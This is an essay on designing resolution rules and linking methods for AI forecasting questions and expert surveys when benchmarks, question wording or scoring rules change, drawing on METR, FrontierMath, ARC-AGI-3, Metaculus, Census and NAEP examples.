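A precise rule can prevent disputes over whether an event counts. In the spring of 2026, LEAP panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Readers may think the rule is too narrow, but they can see how it applies. Rules for benchmark scores also have to cover later changes by the benchmark's owner.

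METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's **time horizon**, the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In August 2025 METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, gives the same model 3 hours 34 minutes. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* introduced a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

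Suppose someone had forecast that a model released by the end of 2025 would reach a horizon of five hours. The January table lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, so the forecast would be right, but lowering that estimate by just over 6% would make it wrong.

LEAP's experts forecast METR's stricter 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Some panelists may have seen this result before answering, so the median may combine forecasts made with and without knowledge of it, as happened with o3.

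The median expert gave an even chance of the 80% horizon reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would rise from 3.1 to eight hours in about six months. METR may not be able to confirm this with its present tasks, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and has already put Mythos's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. If the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, an 80% horizon of eight hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 41 hours. METR would then need longer tasks, and adding them could change the estimates.

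A fair rule would treat the January revision and the March correction differently. The correction fixed the calculation without changing what METR was trying to measure, so it should count if METR publishes it within, say, three months of the deadline. New tasks change the test, so the rule should require a result on a specified version of the task set, and the question should be cancelled if METR no longer produces one. The rule should also specify whether a value that METR calls unreliable counts.

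In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. Some errors may be harmless, but a wrong reference answer makes a correct solution count as a failure. If every error had that effect, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version, and the 2025 result of 40.7% would mean that AI had solved about 70% of the problems without errors. That is an extreme case, but it shows that the result matched the forecast of 40% so closely partly because of undetected errors.

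LEAP's median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. In the extreme case, a system could have reached 75% on the old version only by reproducing its mistakes. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The forecast therefore looks much too low, even though it may have covered only the easier tiers.

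The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43, which can change a model's score even without new answers. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the 50, and Epoch simply removed seven problems. The score would rise from 40% to 47% if the model had failed all seven, and fall to 30% if it had solved them all. A fair rule would name the tiers and the version. It would also have Epoch re-mark old answers where a reference answer was wrong, and compare forecasts with results only on problems that were in the benchmark when people made their forecasts. The rule should also require someone to keep the models' answers so that Epoch can re-mark them.

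**ARC-AGI-3.** This benchmark tests whether AI can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments function. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The environments were the same, but the scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that favours no company, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

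Whether a forecast that AI would pass 90% in 2026 is right depends on which score is used, 62.7% or 99.9%. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, which makes sense because every model works under the same conditions. For a question about the best that AI can do, 99.9% is the better answer, since the harness is part of the system. A fair rule would state whether the question is about comparing models or about the best that AI can do, and would name the harness. If it allows other harnesses, it should say who may build them and whether they may contain anything designed for this benchmark.

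Even the starting point for forecasts changed. The foundation's first paper, in March 2026, reported a best score of 0.37%, and the April revision reported 0.50%. The later score is 35% higher, which would give a forecaster who thinks in doublings a different starting point, though the 0.13-point difference itself is unlikely to affect anyone's forecast.

### A question that nobody rewrote

The forecasting website Metaculus has kept a question about "weakly general AI" open since 2020. A single system has to pass four tests:

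- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition;
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance test, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

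The tests have become dated, although their wording hasn't changed. The Loebner Prize last took place in 2019. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, which made sense for a system built for the purpose. A current language model is trained on much of the web and has probably seen more than that, so it could answer every question correctly and still fail the condition. The game condition requires someone to set up a long run with a general-purpose model, and few developers have a reason to do so now that they compete on other benchmarks.

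In August 2025 the median date was April 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028, according to Metaculus's list of questions, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The date moved 16 months later in 11 months, so the expected wait grew from about 20 months to 25, even though AI improved quickly on most other measures that year. As a trend in AI itself, this would be as implausible as the fall in the OECD's numeracy ratings for AI.

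The change could have several causes. Forecasters can join or leave Metaculus, and the median alone doesn't show whether the same people revised their dates. Some may have decided that the remaining tests are harder than they had thought. Others may be forecasting when somebody will run the tests and Metaculus will accept the result. They could be confident that current AI could pass all four and still give a late date, because no one is organising the Turing test.

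## How to link an old question to a new one

Metaculus has kept the wording of its question for six years, but the question still went out of date. Organisers of a long series will therefore have to revise something eventually. If they measure the effect of the revision when they make it, they can link the new answers to the old ones and continue the series. The methods for doing this come from survey research and educational testing, where reading scores from the 1980s showed how much harm an unmeasured change can do.

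### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of American pupils. Its 1986 results suggested that 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds read much worse than pupils of the same ages had in 1984, while 13-year-olds read slightly better. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reports that NAEP's director called the data "unbelievable". Scores on the assessment's other tests looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline in reading. Investigators considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day of testing had affected scores, but it did not explain the results.

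A panel of 15 experts blamed the apparent decline on changes in the test's design and administration. Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had to answer more background questions (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*). But one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard University, thought the decline was real and that the shift away from phonics might have harmed weaker readers. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, answered that curricula don't change that fast.

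To check an apparent fall in reading scores between 1984 and 1986, NAEP gave pupils both years' tests in 1988. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the results. It concluded that reading had declined only slightly and had recovered by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). Most of the apparent fall probably arose because the 1986 test presented the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) also attributes part of it to a change in the order of the questions. For example, pupils may do worse on a question at the end of a booklet because they are tired or short of time.

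The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure", but added in the next sentence that this was impossible to follow exactly (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). NAEP tried anyway and kept its long-term test almost unchanged through the 1990s. Haertel thinks the questions became so dated that the test may have become worse at measuring change.

NAEP investigated the fall and the OECD questioned its numeracy ratings because the results were implausible. A false rise of the expected size would probably have gone unnoticed. Organisers should therefore measure the effect of every revision, even when the results are believable.

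### The arithmetic of a link

Suppose the old wording of a question gave 40% in round one. In round two, a random half of the experts answer the old wording, which gives 70%, and the other half answer the new wording, which gives 55%.

*wording effect = 55 − 70 = −15 points*

*rise with the wording held fixed = 70 − 40 = 30 points*

Someone who saw only the 40% and the 55% would think the rise was 15 points, half its real size. The 30-point rise excludes the wording effect, but it could still reflect a change in who answered.

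From round three, everyone can answer the new wording. To draw one continuous line, the organisers have to estimate how experts would have answered the new wording in round one. That estimate depends on how they think the wording affects the ratings.

| Assumption about the new wording | Estimate for round one | Rise to round two |
|---|---|---|
| It lowers every result by 15 points | 25% | 30 points |
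| It multiplies every result by 55/70 | 31% | 24 points |
| It multiplies the odds by a fixed factor | 26% | 29 points |

The odds are the chance of a Yes divided by the chance of a No, so 70% means odds of 7 to 3. The round-two results fit all three assumptions equally well. Subtracting 15 points fails near the ends of the scale, where 10% would become −5%, and the changing gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is also evidence against a fixed correction. Working with odds keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%, so it is the best default for percentages.

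The wording effect can also vary from one respondent to another. Haertel describes how NAEP changed the procedures for its long-term test in 2004 and ran the old and new versions side by side. Under the new procedures, the average reading score of 9-year-olds was three points lower, but the drop was seven points at the 10th percentile and only one point at the 90th. This was partly because the new rules excluded fewer pupils with disabilities. Adding three points to every new score would have been too much for the best readers and too little for the weakest. NAEP reported both results for 2004 and started a new trend line. A survey of experts can do the same, and should show the wording effect separately for easy and hard items.

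### A break without an overlap

The US Census Bureau changed a question about AI without such an overlap, as far as the published results show. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the Bureau asked firms from September 2023 to October 2025 whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced that phrase with "in any business function", so a firm that uses AI only for marketing or accounts now counts. EIG, an American research group, puts the share of firms using AI at 10% in September under the old wording and 17.3% under the new one.

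No firms answered the old wording in November, so the wording effect has to be estimated by extrapolating the old series. That series rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, or about 0.27 points a month. Two more months at that pace would have added about half a point, so the new wording would account for nearly seven points of the 7.3-point rise. This estimate depends on the assumption that adoption did not suddenly speed up that autumn.

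It is harder to estimate what the earlier figures would have been under the new wording. If we add 7.3 points to the 4.6% from the beginning of 2024, we get 11.9%, which means adoption grew by less than half by November 2025. If we multiply by 1.73 instead, we get 8%, which means adoption more than doubled. The old answers give only a minimum, because any firm that used AI to produce goods or services must also have used it in some business function.

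The Federal Reserve (2026) explains the change in a note under its chart, and anyone who reproduces the series should do at least that. Results from after the change are comparable with each other. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Readers still have to check how each source counts firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when it weights firms by number of employees.

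### Split samples and how many people they need

A split sample assumes that the two groups would have given the same average answer to the same question, apart from chance. Random assignment makes this reasonable, but chance differences can be large in small groups. The standard error gives their typical size. If individual answers have a standard deviation of *s* and the groups contain *n₁* and *n₂* people, then:

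*standard error of the wording effect = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)*

The table applies this to answers with a standard deviation of 30 points. In the last row, each expert answers both versions, so only the variation in the difference between each expert's two answers matters. That difference has a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Design | Standard error | 95% confidence interval if the estimate is −15 |
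|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 250 | 2.7 points | −20 to −10 |
| Groups of 5 and 6 | 18 points | −56 to +26 |
| 11 experts who answer both versions | 4.5 points | −25 to −5 |

A survey as large as AI Impacts' has more than enough respondents for a split sample, but splitting a panel as small as the OECD's would provide almost no useful information. These calculations apply to average ratings, not to the OECD's majority measure, which can jump when one person changes their vote. Organisers can estimate that measure's uncertainty by randomly drawing many new panels from the original one, with some experts appearing more than once, and seeing how much the result varies.

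Even a precise split sample measures the wording effect only in the round in which it is run. Kolen warns in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that a link between two different tests may not hold in other years, and that researchers can check this only by repeating the comparison. Wording effects in AI surveys are likely to change over time. Adding "reliably" to a question about whether AI can solve an item may lower ratings a lot while systems are erratic, but hardly at all once they almost never fail.

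The organisers can monitor this drift by keeping a small group on the old wording. If 100 of 500 respondents still get the old wording and 400 get the new one, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 3.4 points, not much larger than with equal groups.

Each link also adds error to comparisons across it, a problem Haertel notes for NAEP. If every round has 500 new respondents and each revision comes with an equal split sample, the standard error of the change between the first and last rounds is 1.9 points if the wording never changes, 3.3 points with one link and 4.2 points with two. Several small revisions in successive rounds therefore make the trend less precise than one larger revision would.

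### Asking the same experts both questions

When the same experts answer both versions, each expert is compared with themselves, so differences between optimists and pessimists cancel out. The 11 experts in the table give as precise an estimate as a split sample of 176 people. This precision depends on the correlation between the two sets of answers, which is about 0.88 here (the standard deviation is 30 for the answers and 15 for the differences). If the correlation were only 0.5, the standard error would double to nine points.

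The main danger is that the first answer influences the second. People like to appear consistent, so an expert who has just rated an item at 70% may be reluctant to rate nearly the same question at 55%. Reversing the order for half of the experts does not solve this.

| Group | First answer | Second answer | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording first | Old: 70% | New: 65% | −5 |
| New wording first | New: 55% | Old: 60% | −5 |

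Both groups show a wording effect of −5 points, but their first answers, which no earlier answer had influenced, differ by 15 points. Reversing the order helps with disturbances that shift all second answers in the same direction, such as fatigue. To detect the pull towards consistency, the organisers have to compare only the first answers, which makes the exercise a split sample again. With 11 experts, that comparison has a standard error of 18 points, which is too large to detect the pull.

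A better method for a small panel is to divide the items. Each expert rates half of the items with the old wording and the other half with the new, and the organisers swap the halves for some of the experts. Nobody sees the same item twice. This suits a change in the answer scale or in a phrase attached to each item. It is less suitable for general instructions, such as the OECD's request to imagine one system for the whole test, because experts may go on imagining that system when they reach the other half. For general instructions, experts should use the old version first and the new one a few weeks later. The gap should be short, because any progress in AI during those weeks will count as part of the wording effect.

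### Items that stay the same

When organisers add new items to a test, they can keep some of the old ones as a link, as PIAAC does. Suppose experts give the old items an average of 50% in round one. In round two, they give the old items 70% and the new ones 55%. The rating for the old items therefore rose by 20 points, and the new items are 15 points harder for AI.

Kolen says such common items must represent the content of the whole test and appear in the same context each time. NAEP's 1986 scores show what can happen when the context changes. In a survey of experts, the context includes the instructions and the preceding items. An expert who has just rated ten items with photographs may have a different kind of system in mind than an expert who has just rated ten plain texts.

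An identical item in an identical context can still change in difficulty. Kolen gives the example of a NAEP science question about acid rain, which became easier between 1978 and 1988, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils knew more science. Similarly, a published item can become easier for AI if it enters the training data. Test designers look for items whose difficulty has changed unusually and remove them, but with AI this can also remove evidence of real progress. Suppose ratings rise by 5 points on eight common items and by 60 points on the two that contain pictures. The average rise is 16 points with the picture items and 5 without them. If AI has learned to interpret pictures, 16 is the correct figure, but if only those two items have leaked, it is 5, so the organisers need evidence about the cause before they remove any items.

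Common items also become too easy, as several benchmarks in AI Digest's yearly survey did. Once AI solves nearly all of them, their ratings no longer show how much harder the new items are. Organisers should replace them gradually, while some of the old ones are still difficult. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues advised NAEP to use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. By that rule, organisers of AI surveys with several years between rounds would have to introduce difficult items well before they need them.

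The link is strongest when the old and new tests have the same specification and differ only slightly in difficulty. Kolen calls adjusting for that difference "equating", and the resulting scores are interchangeable. When the content differs substantially, the link is much weaker and depends on strong assumptions. Organisers should sometimes accept a break in the series, because keeping an outdated definition of a subject can hide progress, as *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) notes.

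### Returning experts as a separate group

Analyzing only the returning experts assumes that those who left would have changed their views by the same amount. Suppose 200 experts give an average rating of 50% in round one. The 120 who later return average 60% in that round, and the 80 who leave average 35%. In round two, the returning experts average 70%.

The average rating among the 120 experts who answered both surveys rose by 10 points, from 60% to 70%. Comparing their 70% with the original group's 50% would double the rise, because sceptics were more likely to leave. Even the 10-point rise may not hold for all 200 experts. If the 80 who left had not changed their views, the average rise would be 6 points, and if they had moved up by 20 points, it would be 14. Organisers can't observe how those views changed, but they can compare the first answers of the experts who stayed and those who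 left, and publish a range.

Returning experts also answer the new wording and may reinterpret the task, as Rus did, so this method works best combined with one of the others. A large survey can measure the effects of the wording and of the sample at the same time if it recontacts its earlier respondents and splits both them and the new sample between the two wordings.

### Rescoring old answers

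If only the scoring rule has changed, the organisers can apply the new rule to the old answers, as the OECD did for its 2016 ratings. This needs no new data and adds no sampling error. But the organisers need the individual answers, in enough detail to apply the new rule.

Converting a detailed scale into a simpler one, as the OECD did, is usually possible. Converting a simple scale into a more detailed one gives only a range. Suppose 50% of answers were Yes, 20% Maybe and 30% No, and the organisers want the average on the OECD's later five-point scale. If every Yes meant 75%, every Maybe 50% and every No 0%, the average would be 47.5%. If every Yes meant 100% and every No 25%, with Maybe still at 50%, it would be 67.5%. The old answers are consistent with any average between 47.5% and 67.5%, so a rise of 15 points in the next round could be due entirely to the conversion.

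### Anchoring vignettes

Experts may use the same scale differently, and one expert's standards may change from one round to the next. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a technique health researchers use for this problem. Respondents rate their own health and also the health of imaginary people in short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. Because everyone rates the same imaginary people, differences in these ratings show how each respondent uses the scale.

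In an AI survey, the vignettes would describe imaginary systems. The first might find an answer only if the text repeats words from the question. The second, a better system, might read plain text reliably but fail on charts. The third, the best of the three, might read both but sometimes miss partly hidden objects in photographs. Each expert would rate these three systems and the best current AI on the same 1-to-5 scale.

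*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* shows how to convert such ratings. Three vignettes create seven possible positions: below the lowest, level with it, between the lowest and the middle one, and so on up to above the highest. Suppose an expert's ratings change like this:

| | Weakest system | Middle system | Best system | Current AI | Position of current AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
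| Round one | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 (level with the middle system) |
| Round two | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 (between the middle and best systems) |

The expert rates current AI at 3 both times but has become stricter, and now gives every imaginary system a lower rating. AI has therefore moved up relative to those systems, even though its own rating is unchanged. The result is less clear when an expert gives two vignettes the same rating. If the weakest and middle systems both get a 3, and so does current AI, its position relative to the vignettes could be anything from 2 to 4.

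The method assumes that experts understand each description in the same way (vignette equivalence) and apply the same standards to imaginary systems as to real ones (response consistency). These assumptions often fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both in eight countries in Africa and Asia and found violations between countries, linked to age, sex and education. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, which used the method in a repeated survey, found that the two assumptions partly conflict. More detail helps people understand a description in the same way, but it can make the imaginary patient seem so unlike themselves that they rate the patient by different standards.

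Vignettes describing AI systems may become less useful over time, because a system that seemed impressive in 2016 may seem feeble ten years later. If experts start giving the weakest system the lowest possible rating, that rating no longer shows anything about their standards. *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life* left out an earlier study's most severe vignette because of a similar floor effect. The descriptions should therefore state fixed results, such as which kinds of test item the system solves and how often, and avoid words like "advanced". Vignettes also lengthen the questionnaire, so an organiser with a small panel should first try asking experts to describe the system they have in mind, as the OECD did in 2022.

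### What each round should publish

Later organisers can use these techniques only if earlier rounds leave them enough material. Every round should publish:

- **The complete questionnaire.** This includes the instructions, examples, answer options, starting values and question order, along with every version and the rule for assigning people to it.
- **Each expert's answers.** They should carry a code that stays the same in every round, the date of the answer and the version the expert saw. Uncertain and missing answers belong in the file too, because a later scoring rule may treat them differently.
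- **The recruitment rules.** Later organisers need to know who received an invitation, who answered, who dropped out and how any payment or weighting worked.
- **The items.** If they are secret, the organisers can publish a permanent number and a general description for each one, and keep the exact text and layout with the testing body. A forecast of a benchmark score needs the benchmark's version and the test settings.
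- **The calculation.** The code should reproduce the headline figure, and after a change of scoring rule, the results of at least one earlier round under the new rule.
- **The experts' interpretations.** A short description of the system each expert had in mind is enough.
- **The link itself.** After a revision, the report should show the old and new results for the same round, the estimated effect and its standard error, separately for easy and hard items.

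Replacing names with codes does little to protect anonymity in a panel of 11, because a colleague may recognise an expert from their field and opinions. The OECD named its experts and published their individual averages. Other organisers should ask experts at recruitment for permission to publish their individual answers and to contact them again, because some will be hard to find several years later.
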